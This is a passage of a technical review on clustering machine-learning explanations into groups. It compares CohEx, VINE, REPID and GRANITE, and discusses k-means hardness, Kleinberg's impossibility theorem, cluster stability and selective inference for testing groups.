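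Recomputing lowered within-group error from 0.48 to 0.32, but this gain is less certain because both figures varied by about 0.1 between runs. VINE's error of 0.66 is surprisingly high. VINE can group any cases with similar explanations, wherever they lie in the input space, so with the same SHAP values its best possible error can't exceed the 0.48 of the more restricted clustering. The high figure is therefore probably due to a poor search for groups.

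The last column is hard to interpret. One extra case can hardly change the average of a large group, so changes of 2 or 3 must have another cause. Meng and colleagues recomputed the other methods' explanations after adding the case. If the original explanations used the whole population, these figures mostly measure the change of background.

Agreement between reruns is CohEx's weak point. The measure is the adjusted Rand index, which looks at all pairs of cases. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs that two groupings treat alike, by either putting both cases together or separating them in both groupings. Because some agreement arises by chance, the adjusted version is

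(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is the average for random groupings with the same group sizes. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score 0 on average. In the switching model, the split at x6 = 0 and the split at x1 = 0 agree on half of all pairs, as expected by chance, so their index is 0.

CohEx's 44% is therefore not the share of cases that stayed in the same group. With four groups of equal size, the index would fall to 0.44 if about a quarter of the cases moved to other groups at random. A quarter is still a lot for someone who wants to know which group she belongs to. REPID reached 100% because its tree search makes no random choices and the SHAP values did not change between runs. When LIME replaced SHAP, agreement fell below 2% for every method, including REPID. With LIME, CohEx's within-group error was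 0.059, compared with 0.074 to 0.090 for the others, but it varied by 0.047 between runs.

Meng and colleagues also had to adapt the methods they compared with CohEx. They applied VINE and REPID, which were designed for ICE curves, to SHAP or LIME scores. VINE normally finds a one-condition description for each cluster, but they judged its clusters by their explanations alone and marked them as not disjoint. The criteria also favour CohEx, which minimises the within-group error directly and uses the background that locality requires.

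### Patients and handwritten digits

In a second test, a small decision tree classified artificial patients by their age and the share of relatives with a disease. With LIME, CohEx's within-group error was 0.0006, about half that of VINE and REPID. With GALE, a method that reweights LIME scores, VINE's error matched CohEx's and REPID's was slightly lower, at 0.0005. CohEx's locality loss was 0.005, compared with about 0.1 for the other two.

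Only CohEx found a group in which family history mattered more than age. LIME, computed against the whole population, ranked age first for almost every patient, so averaging its scores was unlikely to reveal such a group. Meng and colleagues argue that the group is real because the tree's main boundary within it depends on family history. This is the paper's best example of how recomputing the explanations changes what a reader learns.

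CohEx no longer had the lowest within-group error when SHAP replaced LIME. Its error was 0.0091, compared with 0.0000 for VINE and REPID. Against a fixed background, the SHAP values of a small tree depend only on which side of each threshold a patient falls, so there are only a few different explanations, and four groups can separate them almost perfectly. Meng and colleagues reply that some of the groups had the same explanation and were therefore less informative. But the natural remedy is to merge those groups, which would also make the result more concise. CohEx still had the lowest locality loss, at 0.13 compared with 0.55 for VINE and REPID.

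The third test used 200 images of the digits 7 and 9 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The neural network had learned to recognise all ten digits. Every method produced groups of very unequal size, and three of VINE's four groups contained only a few images. CohEx had the lowest average within-group error, 1.31, but this was only 0.04 below REPID's and varied by 0.30 between runs. CohEx's explanations gave less weight to the eight digits that were absent from the sample. This is useful for understanding how the network tells a 7 from a 9, but not why it didn't classify an image as a 4.

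### A low error and the wrong groups

None of the three tests measures whether CohEx finds groups whose members follow the same formula. The switching model suggests that CohEx's objective can favour the wrong groups. The table gives the within-group error for three ways of grouping the inputs, with SHAP values recomputed inside each group.

| Groups | Signed SHAP values | Absolute SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
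| One group | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Split at x1 = 0 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Split at x6 = 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

With signed values, the correct split has the highest error of the three. All inputs with negative x6 follow the formula x1 + x2, but their recomputed SHAP values for these features are x1 and x2 themselves, which vary from −1 to 1. The objective counts this variation against the grouping. The signed values also cancel when averaged within each correct group, as they did before recomputing. With absolute values, the correct split has the lowest error, but only by a small margin. The published formulas for CohEx average the scores without taking absolute values.

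Changing the background can also make errors hard to compare between methods. For the model with 10(x3 + x4), recomputing lowers the error among inputs with negative x6 from 8.75 to 0.67. In the original switching model, it raises the error from 0.50 to 0.67. The group is the same in both cases, so the error depends on the background as well as the quality of the grouping. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend rescaling SHAP values from different backgrounds before comparing them, for example by dividing them by the sum of their absolute values.

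### Recomputing without a loop

No independent test of CohEx seems to have appeared. Amoukou and Brunel compare R-LOCO with other regional methods, but not with CohEx.

The closest successor is the tree method in *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026). For every candidate split, GRANITE recomputes the explanations in both parts, using each part as its own background. It then chooses the split that brings two explanation methods, such as ICE curves and partial dependence, closest to agreement. In the switching model, their disagreement equals the spread that GADGET measures, so a split at x6 = 0 again removes all of it. Unlike CohEx with signed SHAP values, GRANITE doesn't penalise a region because its members have different feature values.

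Recomputing the explanations takes little compute because GRANITE runs the model in advance. For each feature and every pair of cases, it combines that feature's value from one case with the remaining values from the other, runs the model on the result, and stores the output. To explain a region, it only has to average the stored outputs for pairs inside it. With 1,000 cases and ten features, this takes about 10 million predictions, and the memory needed grows with the square of the number of cases.

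Herbinger and colleagues also tested GRANITE on bicycle rentals. On test data for a boosted tree ensemble, one level of splits left 30% of the disagreement between ICE curves and partial dependence, two levels left 12%, and three left 4%. These figures can't be compared with CohEx's errors, which measure something else.

Herbinger and colleagues describe CohEx as heuristic and classify it as a special case of GRANITE that reduces the disagreement between SHAP and partial dependence. This classification only loosely matches CohEx's published objective. In the switching model, the correct split eliminates that disagreement but raises CohEx's error for signed SHAP values.

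GRANITE works best when a feature's effect changes abruptly, as it does at x6 = 0. If the effect changes gradually, the tree may need many regions. Herbinger and colleagues suggest leaving interactions between pairs of features in the explanation and splitting only to remove more complex ones. The reader then has fewer regions to study but has to understand how two features act together in each.

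## Why there is no single correct clustering

Repeated runs of CohEx often grouped the cases differently. This is partly because grouping is hard for any kind of data and any purpose, not just for explanations.

### Too many groupings to check

Twenty cases can form four non-empty groups in 45,232,115,901 ways. A computer that checked a million groupings per second would need about 12.6 hours to compare them all. For 40 cases, it would need about 1.6 billion years.

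k-means minimises the squared distances from cases to their nearest centres. Some methods for solving it exactly are faster than checking every grouping, but they are still slow in general. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Parameterized Euclidean k-means* (2026) refers to an exact algorithm whose running time grows as n^(kd+1), for n cases, k groups and d features. With 1,000 cases, two groups and six features, that is on the order of 10³⁹ steps.

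Finding the best solution is NP-hard, even with only two groups if the number of features can grow, or with only two features if the number of groups can grow. Researchers often asserted this before anyone had a valid proof. Aloise and Hansen (2007), in *On the Complexity of Minimum Sum-of-Squares Clustering*, showed that a published proof was wrong, and Aloise, Deshpande and Hansen (2009), in *NP-hardness of Euclidean sum-of-squares clustering*, gave a new one.

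Accepting an approximate solution makes the problem only partly easier. *The Hardness of Approximation of Euclidean k-means* (2015) proves that getting within some constant factor of the minimum is already NP-hard, and later work showed that this factor is at least 1.015. The best polynomial-time guarantee is much looser, with the algorithm in *Spectral Dual Fitting for k-Means* (2026) guaranteeing a result below about 3.7 times the minimum. Some methods can get arbitrarily close to the minimum, but *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means* (Karthik, 2026) gives evidence that their running time must grow almost exponentially with the number of groups. That growth matters less for explanations than for most uses of clustering, since few readers want more than a handful of groups.

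Most software assigns every case to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its cases, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The result depends on the starting centres. Suppose four cases lie at the corners of a rectangle 10 units wide and 1 unit high. The best two groups are the left pair and the right pair, with a total squared distance to the centres of 1. If the starting centres are the two cases on the left, the algorithm groups the top two cases together and the bottom two together, then stops with a total of 100. When the starting centres are two different cases picked at random, the algorithm ends with this worse grouping a third of the time.

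*k-means++* (Arthur and Vassilvitskii, 2007) chooses the starting centres more carefully. The first is a random case. Each further centre is also a random case, but the chance of choosing a case is proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre chosen so far. In the rectangle, both centres then land on the same side only once in 202 starts. Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that the expected sum of squared distances from cases to their nearest centres is at most 8(ln k + 2) times the minimum, which is about 21.5 times for two groups.

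That guarantee applies to the value of the objective being minimized, not to which cases end up together. On the switching model's inputs, this value is only 14% higher with all cases in one group than with the best division into two.

### Six equally good cuts

Each of the switching model's six features has variance 1/3, so the total variance is 2. Cutting any one feature at 0 reduces that feature's variance to 1/12 on both sides and leaves the others unchanged, so the total falls to 1.75. A slanted cut reduces the total less. For instance, the cut along x1 + x2 = 0 leaves about 1.78.

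The six cuts are therefore tied, and only the cut at x6 = 0 matches the model. In a finite sample, chance determines which cut scores best, and the cut at x6 = 0 does so about one time in six. Neither a larger sample nor a better algorithm helps, because all six cuts are optimal for the underlying distribution.

Amoukou and Brunel argue that k-means on the inputs "merely rediscovers" x6. They place the two centres at x6 = −0.5 and x6 = 0.5, with all other coordinates 0, and show that the border between them depends only on x6. But the same derivation works for x5 if the centres start at x5 = −0.5 and x5 = 0.5. Their own tree for the input clusters splits first on x5, which fits this tie between x5 and x6 better than their derivation does.

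### What counts as far apart

If we now multiply x5 by ten, as when converting a length from centimetres to millimetres, and adjust the model so that its outputs stay the same, the total variance rises to 35. A cut on x5 lowers it to 10, while a cut on x6 lowers it only to 34.75, so k-means cuts on x5, which the model ignores.

The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, which makes the result independent of the units but here only restores the six-way tie. Stretching x6 slightly would make k-means find the right groups, but an analyst would have to know the groups already to choose x6.

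Attributions avoid the problem of units because they are all in the units of the output (or their squares, for LOCO). Rescaling x5 doesn't change them. But standardising attributions can do harm. The estimated LOCO scores of x5 are only noise, and dividing them by their small standard deviation gives that noise as much weight as the scores of x1. Clustering shares, as Ibrahim and colleagues do, treats a case with scores of 0.01 for x1 and x2 like one with scores of 1 for both. This suits a reader who wants to know which features matter, but not one who wants to know how much they matter.

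**Correlated features.** If two features carry the same information, distances count it twice. If we add x7, an exact copy of x6, a cut at x6 = 0 lowers the total variance by 0.5 instead of 0.25, and k-means picks the right groups. This is luck, because k-means would have cut on x5 if x7 had been a copy of x5. Mahalanobis distance corrects for correlation by rescaling the data until the features are uncorrelated, but it is undefined for exact copies, and it can also shrink the direction that separates real groups.

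Copying a feature also changes the attributions, and the change depends on the method. At the input (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, any, −0.5), x6 had a Shapley value of −0.30 before it was copied. If absent features are drawn independently, x6 keeps its −0.30 and its copy, x7, receives 0. If they are drawn only from matching cases, x6 and x7 each receive −0.10, so together they contribute 0.02 to the squared length of the attribution, down from 0.09 for x6 alone. With LOCO, both score 0. In this example that improves the split at x6 = 0, which now removes 38% of the variance in the scores, up from 23%, because the score of x6 was the one that varied most.

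**Mixed data types.** No fact about the world determines how many years of age equal the difference between renting and owning a home. Standardising the features gives an answer, but it leads k-means to favour splits on yes-or-no features. A cut between the two values of a yes-or-no feature removes all of its variance, while a cut through the middle of a uniform feature removes only three quarters. If we add a coin flip to the switching model and standardise everything, k-means will group the inputs by the coin. Rare categories get even more weight when individual cases are compared. If 1% of cases have some property, the squared distance on that feature between a case with it and a case without it is about 101, compared with an average of 2 between two random cases on any standardised feature.

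Gower's distance, a common alternative, divides numerical differences by the feature's range and counts any two different categories as 1 apart. The coin flip then adds 1/2 on average to the distance between two random cases, while a uniform feature adds 1/3, so the coin flip still has more influence. Attributions are numbers for every type of feature, but a categorical feature stored as several yes-or-no columns gets one for each column. Analysts usually add these up so that the result depends less on how the feature is coded.

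As features are added, the distances between random pairs of cases become more alike. For independent uniform features, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 48% of its average with six features and 5% with 600. If the model ignores 594 of the 600 features, the cut at x6 = 0 removes 0.125% of the total variance, and 599 other cuts remove just as much.

Exact attributions don't have this problem, because ignored features score 0 for every case, but estimated attributions do. If every estimated LOCO score has an independent error of 0.02, the 594 ignored features add about 0.48 to the average squared distance between two cases, which is more than the squared distance of 0.44 between the centres of the two correct groups.

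### How many groups

K-means needs the number of groups, k, in advance. Choosing the k with the lowest total squared distance doesn't work, because more groups always allow a lower total, down to 0 when every case is its own group. The elbow rule is to plot the lowest total found for each k and pick the k after which the curve flattens.

The silhouette score, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1987, compares each case's own group with its nearest alternative. Let a be the average distance from a case to the other members of its group, and b the average distance to the members of whichever other group is closest on average. The case's score is

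(b − a) / max(a, b),

which is near 1 if the case is much closer to its own group and negative if it is closer to another. The analyst averages the score over all cases and picks the k with the highest average. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as a starting point for their method, and it correctly gave two groups on their artificial data.

The two rules can disagree even on simple data. Suppose a feature's attribution is 0, 1, 10 or 11, each in a quarter of the cases.

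| Number of groups | Average squared distance to the centre | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.25 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

The elbow is clearly at two groups, but the silhouette is highest at four. If the attributions in each quarter are instead spread evenly over a width of 0.3, the silhouette for four groups drops to about 0.90, and the silhouette is then highest at two groups as well. A reader who cares about the difference between 10 and 11 will still want four groups.

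The silhouette can also be highest for a number of groups that is too large or too small to be useful. If a small decision tree produces 40 different lists of SHAP values, each shared by at least two cases, then 40 groups get a perfect score, however slight the differences between them. A few cases with very large attributions can instead make two groups score best, one containing those cases and the other containing all the rest.

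Neither rule helps much with the inputs of the switching model. The curve has no clear elbow, since even the 64 groups formed by cutting all six features at 0 leave a quarter of the variance within groups. The silhouette is about 0.12 for a cut at 0 on any of the six features. It is also undefined for a single group, so it can't show that the data should be left undivided.

### Kleinberg's three axioms

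One might hope that these difficulties belong to k-means and that some other method avoids them. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered every method that takes the distances between cases and returns a grouping. He asked for three properties:

- **Scale-invariance:** multiplying all distances by the same positive number doesn't change the groups.
- **Richness:** every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
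- **Consistency:** if distances within the groups shrink and distances between the groups grow, the method returns the same groups.

He proved that no method has all three. Comparing a fine grouping of six cases (AB, CD, EF) with a coarse one (ABCD, EF) shows why.

1. By richness, some distances lead to the fine grouping and others to the coarse one.
2. By consistency, the method must return the coarse grouping whenever the distances within its groups are small enough and those between them large enough. The same is true of the fine grouping, with limits of its own.
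3. Make the distances within the three pairs minute, those between AB and CD moderate, and those from these four cases to EF huge. With suitable values, the method returns the coarse grouping.
4. Multiply everything until the moderate distances are large enough to separate AB from CD. If the minute distances were small enough to start with, they still meet the limit for the fine grouping, so the method has to return that one.
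5. By scale-invariance, the result can't have changed, which is a contradiction.

Any two of the properties are compatible. Single-linkage clustering repeatedly joins the two groups with the closest pair of members, and Kleinberg shows that the property it lacks depends on when it stops. It lacks richness if it stops at a fixed number of groups, scale-invariance if it stops at a fixed distance, and consistency if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance.

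K-means lacks richness because it fixes the number of groups, and it also lacks consistency. Suppose 1,000 cases are all at distance 1 from each other, and ten almost identical cases are at distance 1.1 from them. If each centre has to be one of the cases, the best two centres are one in each set. If we then divide the 1,000 cases into two halves and shrink the distances within each half to 0.1, a consistent method would keep the same groups. But the total squared distance from cases to their nearest centre is now about 505 with one centre in each set and only 22 with one in each half, so the groups change.

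The theorem depends partly on the number of groups being left open. If the user fixes that number, single-linkage is scale-invariant and consistent and can return every grouping with that many groups. The contradiction arises because a method without a fixed unit of distance must return either the coarse or the fine structure when the data contain both, as the attributions of 0, 1, 10 and 11 do.

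### Axioms for a score

Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, blame the impossibility on how Kleinberg stated the problem, particularly the consistency axiom. They draw six clusters and then move some of them further apart, as the axiom allows. The result looks much more like three clusters than six. A sensible method should be free to change its answer, but consistency requires it to keep the original six clusters.

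They instead propose axioms for a measure that scores a given grouping. Their version of consistency requires only that a grouping's score not get worse when its groups become tighter and further apart, even if another grouping's score improves more. This axiom can hold together with scale-invariance, richness, and a requirement that the names of the cases don't matter.

They prove it with an example called relative margin. This measure takes one member of each group as its centre, divides each case's distance to the nearest centre by its distance to the second nearest, and averages these ratios. The score is the lowest average over all choices of centres, and a lower score is better. With the two average LOCO vectors as centres, the ratio for the running input to the switching model is about 0.87, so the input only just belongs to its group.

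Ackerman and Ben-David's reply to Kleinberg shows that people can judge groupings by coherent standards, but it doesn't provide a single standard. It offers several measures, some suited to compact groups and others to long chains of neighbouring cases. The reply also doesn't overturn the theorem. Always picking the grouping with the best score is itself a clustering method in Kleinberg's sense, and with four or more cases it will violate his consistency axiom. The best conclusion is that this axiom is too strict.

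### Do true clusters exist?

Papers on new clustering methods often claim that the methods find the "true" or "natural" groups. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, notes that most of these papers never define those terms. A method such as k-means implicitly defines the right clusters as those whose centres represent the cases with the least squared error. That definition suits anyone who wants to summarise cases by centres, but not a biologist who wants to find species. Members of one species can differ greatly in size and live far apart, so k-means is likely to split them.

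Testing methods on data with known classes doesn't establish a single correct clustering, because the same cases can belong to several real categories. In Hennig's example of an attitude survey, men and women are real groups but may give the same answers. Social classes depend on whether one looks at ownership, occupation, education or contacts. Defining the true groups by a probability model doesn't solve the problem either, because two distributions can have different numbers of components and still be so similar that one would need a vast sample to tell them apart.

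von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, go further and argue that nobody can evaluate a clustering algorithm without knowing what the user wants to do with the result. Ben-David (2018), in *Clustering*, considers the choice of algorithm the field's most important challenge, since different algorithms often give drastically different results.

Hennig distinguishes realist aims, such as discovering species, from constructive ones, such as dividing customers into convenient segments. With either aim, the researcher has to decide what should make cases belong together, but the data then constrain the clustering. Following the same idea, *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) reports separate scores for qualities such as small distances within clusters and clear gaps between them, instead of one combined score.

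Explaining a model is an unusually well-defined purpose for clustering. An analyst can check how well each group's explanation reproduces the model's outputs, and this check breaks the six-way tie. The table compares ways to split the switching model's inputs in two, explaining each side either by its own linear formula or by its average output alone.

| Cut at 0 | Input variance left | R² with linear formulas | R² with average outputs |
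|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| x5 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Any one of x1 to x4 | 1.75 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| x6 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0 |

If each group is explained by a linear formula, x6 is the right variable to split on. If each group is explained by its average output instead, splitting at x6 = 0 is useless because both sides average 0, and splitting on any of x1 to x4 is better. The purpose of explaining the model therefore doesn't determine the groups until someone chooses the form of the explanation.

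The right grouping also depends on the question being asked. For the model that returns x2 or −x2 depending on the sign of x1, one group is enough to show which features matter, but showing the direction of x2's effect takes two. In the lending example, where the switching model must return at least 1 for a loan to be approved, one refused applicant in eight could get the loan by changing only the sign of x6. These applicants are on both sides of x6 = 0, so the model applies different formulas to them, but they form one group for someone giving them advice.

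Some models have regions that don't depend on what anyone wants to know, such as the linear pieces of many neural networks. But a network can have far more pieces than a reader could study. To merge them into a few groups, someone must decide how much error to accept, and different error limits can lead to different groups.

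## Whether the groups found are stable and real

A clustering algorithm returns groups even when the cases have no group structure, so a reader needs evidence that the groups reflect the model. The usual evidence is stability, meaning that the groups reappear when someone repeats the analysis. There are at least four ways to repeat it.

| What the analyst repeats | What agreement shows |
|---|---|
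| The clustering, on the same cases and explanations | The groups don't depend on a lucky random start |
| The sampling of cases, with the same model | The groups aren't peculiar to the cases at hand |
| The training, with the same learning method | The groups don't depend on accidents of training |
| The training, with a different model of equal accuracy | The groups don't depend on the choice of model |

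Agreement between reruns is the weakest evidence that groups are stable and real, because an algorithm without random choices always produces the same groups from the same data. Disagreement is more informative, because when CohEx moves a person to another group on a rerun, the explanation she receives depends partly on chance.

*Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) defines instability as the expected distance between the clusterings of two independent samples. For k-means, we measure this distance by assigning all cases from both samples to the nearest centre in each clustering, matching the group labels as well as possible, and counting the share of cases that still disagree. Six cuts of the switching model's inputs are equally good, so two samples lead to the same cut only one time in six. Otherwise half of the cases disagree, which gives an instability of 5/6 × 1/2, or about 0.42.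 Two random halves would score 0.5. The model may still have groups, but clustering its inputs doesn't find them reliably.

Refitting the model changes its explanations and may change the groups too. Suppose one refit of the switching model places the switch at x6 = −0.02 and another places it at x6 = 0.03. Only the 2.5% of inputs between these values change groups, so the groups stay nearly the same.

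**Different models.** A group can keep the same members across models that predict about equally well, even though its explanation changes. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the set of such models, called the Rashomon set, as all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best one observed. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which two features are perfectly correlated and each of two models relies on one of them. If the data include x7, the copy of x6, one model can use x6 to separate the two groups of cases and another can use x7. The groups are the same in both models, but Shapley values that draw absent features independently will credit x6 in the first model and x7 in the second.

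According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), earlier work found that a feature's importance can vary widely among near-optimal models, which together form the Rashomon set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites a study in which explanations within a Rashomon set became more stable as the training data grew. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if K of n training examples change, every model in the old set still belongs to the new one after a small increase in the tolerance, proportional to K/n. This suggests looking for groups that appear in most near-optimal models instead of relying on one model.

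### Stable but wrong

A clustering can pass all four tests and still be wrong. When x5 is multiplied by ten, k-means on the inputs splits the data at x5 = 0, although the model ignores x5. This split appears in every rerun and every large sample, and refitting or replacing the model doesn't change it because the inputs don't depend on the model.

A stable result can also have the wrong number of groups. In one of von Luxburg's examples, the data contain three clusters, two of which are close together. If the user asks for two groups, k-means merges the close pair every time, provided it finds the best solution. Stability also means little when the repeated data sets are almost identical, because nearly any clustering will then be stable. But if the data sets differ too much, real structure disappears, and von Luxburg notes that the right balance is hard to find in practice.

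One safeguard is to compare the groups' stability with the stability found in data without groups. Shuffling each column separately creates such data by breaking the links between features while keeping each feature's distribution. In the data with the stretched x5, the cut at x5 = 0 is just as stable after shuffling, so its stability is not evidence of groups.

Groups can pass this comparison without reflecting how the model behaves. For example, the inputs might contain two distinct kinds of patient whom the model treats in the same way. To test whether the groups reflect the model's behaviour, we have to check how well each group's explanation reproduces the model's outputs. When the explanations are linear formulas, the cut at x6 = 0 does better on this check than the cut at x5 = 0.

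### Combining many clusterings

Instead of only measuring how much clusterings disagree, an analyst can combine them. In evidence accumulation clustering, which Fred and Jain proposed in 2005, the similarity of two cases i and j is

Aᵢⱼ = (number of clusterings that put i and j in the same group) / (number of clusterings).

A final clustering then uses these similarities in place of the original data. *Ensemble Clustering via Co-association Matrix Self-enhancement* (2022) describes these methods as the mainstream way to combine clusterings.

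Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, use the method to group cars by the features that predict their fuel economy. They start with TabPFN, an accurate, pretrained black-box model for tabular data. For each of 157 test cars, they fit a separate linear model to 235 training cars, with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. A training car gets more weight if TabPFN predicts a similar fuel economy for it and the test car. One extra observation pulls the linear model towards TabPFN's prediction for the test car. They then form the groups in four steps.

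1. Cluster the 157 lists of eight coefficients with k-means. The silhouette score selects three groups.
2. Add a little random noise to the fitting problem, refit all 157 models and cluster the new coefficients into three groups. Repeat this 100 times.
3. For each pair of cars, calculate the share of the 100 clusterings that put them in the same group.
4. Form three final groups by average linkage, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are most similar on average.

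The number of cylinders helped predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars, and engine displacement helped among the most efficient. A single linear model for all cars gave both features a coefficient of zero. The local models had an average squared error of 5.59, about half the single linear model's 10.81 and close to TabPFN's 5.25.

These refits are a mild version of repeating the training. Only the noise changes, while TabPFN's predictions and the weights on the training cars stay the same. Craig and colleagues kept these fixed because resampling the data could also change which cars count as similar, and the two kinds of variation would be hard to tell apart. As a result, they didn't test whether they would find the same groups with a new sample of cars or a different black box. They repeated their accuracy comparisons with other data splits and other black boxes, but not the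 grouping. Their stability proof concerns the probability that a local model selects a given feature, not the probability that a car belongs to a given group, and their simulations with known answers don't test the groups either.

The final step returns three groups no matter how much the 100 clusterings disagree. If we applied evidence accumulation to the switching model's inputs and each of the six tied cuts came up equally often, two cases on the same side of x6 = 0 would share a group in 58% of clusterings on average, and two cases on opposite sides in 42%. Average linkage would still produce two groups, but anyone who saw these percentages would doubt the groups. Craig and colleagues don't report such figures for the cars.

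The three groups could also be slices of a gradual change. If two cars have the same predicted fuel economy, their local models give the training cars identical weights. The models can then differ only because of the extra observation, which has about 15% of the total weight in a typical fit. The coefficients therefore probably change smoothly from the least to the most efficient cars. K-means can cut a smooth change in the same places every time. For example, if a single coefficient were spread evenly between 0 and 1, k-means with three groups would always cut near 1/3 and 2/3.

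Some differences between cases may not show up at all, because cases with similar predictions can follow different formulas. In one of the paper's simulations, the true effect of x3 was 2 + x1 − x2. The correlation between the fitted and true effects was 0.14 to 0.34, compared with 0.63 to 0.79 for the other two features that mattered. In the switching model, an output of 0.4 is equally common on both sides of x6 = 0, so the weights would mix the two formulas equally in every refit, and only the extra observation could help separate them.

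Craig and colleagues also grouped 215 breast cancer patients by the genes that predict the activity of BRCA1, a gene linked to early breast cancer. Two other genes each mattered mainly in one of the five groups, and earlier studies had reported both as tumour suppressors. Those studies make the two genes' role more plausible, but they don't show that the same groups would appear in other patients.

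### Testing groups on the data that defined them

Analysts often support their groups by testing whether the group averages differ significantly. The standard tests assume that the analyst chose the groups before seeing the data. If the analyst uses the same data to define the groups and to test them, the tests find significant differences even when the groups are not real.

Suppose we draw 100 values from a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and split them at their mean. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8. The standard deviation within each half is about 0.6, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.12. The gap of 1.6 is therefore about 13 standard errors, and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value far below one in a billion. But the two halves differ only because we sorted the values, which all came from one population.

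Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, measured the problem in simulations. When the data had no real groups, standard 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters contained the true value only 37% of the time. For the average outcome in a region found by a regression tree, the figure was 36%, so groups defined by rules have the same problem. The intervals for clusters contained the true value 86% of the time with a medium signal and 91% with a strong one, so the problem is worst when the groups are most doubtful.

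### Held-out data

Finding the groups in one half of the data and testing them in the other does not solve this problem if the analyst uses the same measurements to assign the held-out cases to groups and to compare the groups. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) show this in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. In the bell curve example, a second sample split at 0 has the same gap of 1.6.

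Group explanations can avoid this problem because every case has both inputs and an attribution. An analyst can turn the clusters from the first half into a rule over the inputs, such as "x6 below 0", apply it to the second half, and compare the attributions on either side of the boundary. The difference should disappear if the clusters reflected only noise in the estimated attributions. If it remains, the attributions do differ between the two regions, though they may change gradually, in which case the exact boundary could still be arbitrary.

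Another approach is to split each measurement instead of the sample. Data thinning splits a noisy measurement into two parts, one for clustering and one for the test. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) stresses that the two parts must be independent, which is hard to ensure in practice. Independence is easier to ensure for attributions that vary because of random sampling, such as most SHAP estimates. The analyst can estimate every attribution twice, with separate random draws and separate reference cases, then cluster the first set of estimates and compare the groups on the second.

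### Selective inference

Gao and colleagues use all the data for both steps and correct the test instead. Their p-value is the probability, if the true averages were equal, of a gap between the clusters at least as large as the observed one, counting only data sets that would have led to the same two clusters. To calculate it, they move the two clusters together or apart along the line between their averages and work out for which gaps the algorithm would still return them. In one example, the observed gap is 4 and the algorithm returns the same clusters for any gap of at least 2.8, so the observed gap should be compared only with gaps of at least 2.8.

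In a test of the method, an algorithm divided 600 blood cells of a single type into three clusters. The standard test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, while the corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. For a mixture of three cell types, the corrected p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷.

The correction can also miss real differences. Gao and colleagues clustered penguins by bill and flipper length, and compared five pairs of clusters that contained different species. The corrected p-value was above 0.05 for three pairs, although the clusters looked clearly separate in at least some of the plots. A large p-value is therefore not evidence that two groups are the same.

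The method assumes that the cases are independent, the measurements are normally distributed around their true values, and their variance is known. In practice, the variance has to be estimated. Overestimating it still limits false positives in large samples but makes real differences harder to detect. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the approach to single features and to k-means, also for normally distributed data.

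Attributions often violate these assumptions. LOCO scores based on exact models can't be negative, and in the switching model half of the scores for x1 are exactly 0. SHAP estimates that share reference cases aren't independent. Corrected p-values for clusters of attributions are therefore only a rough guide, and fresh estimates are usually safer.

### The cost of small groups

Even real groups are harder to describe accurately when they are small. Dividing 1,000 examples into 20 equal groups leaves 50 in each, which multiplies the standard error of an average by √20, or about 4.5, if the spread stays the same.

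Grouping similar cases offsets some of this loss because the spread within each group is smaller. If the grouping removes 75% of the variance, the standard deviation halves and the standard error is only about 2.2 times as large as before. The 20 groups would have to remove 95% of the variance to keep the standard error unchanged. The benefit can also differ between groups. When we split 1,000 inputs to the switching model at x6 = 0, the standard error of x1's average LOCO score rises from about 0.009 to 0.013 on the negative side but falls to 0 on the positive side, where every score is 0.

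Picking out the most striking group adds another error. If 20 groups have the same true average, a 90% confidence interval around the highest measured average contains the true one only about 36% of the time. Neufeld and colleagues call this problem the winner's curse. Measuring the chosen group again on new cases avoids it.

### Groups in the model and groups in the population

The tests a group has to pass depend on whether the claim is about the model or the population. Suppose a bank says that its lending model treats two groups of applicants differently. To check this, an auditor can fix the boundary between the groups, run the model on new inputs from both sides, and see whether each group's explanation reproduces the outputs. She can also change the feature that defines the boundary and see whether the formula changes. These checks don't require recorded outcomes, and the groups don't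 have to reappear when the model is refitted, because the bank's decisions come from the deployed model. If an overfitted model treats 20 applicants differently because of a quirk in its training data, that group is real in the model and matters to those applicants.

A claim that two kinds of applicant repay their loans for different reasons is about the population. Testing it requires new cases with recorded outcomes, and the groups should also reappear when the model is refitted and in other models of equal accuracy. This stricter standard applies to the car groups because Craig and colleagues fit their local models to recorded fuel economy, not to a black box's outputs as LIME does. To show that the three groups exist among cars in general, they would need to find them again in cars not used in the analysis.

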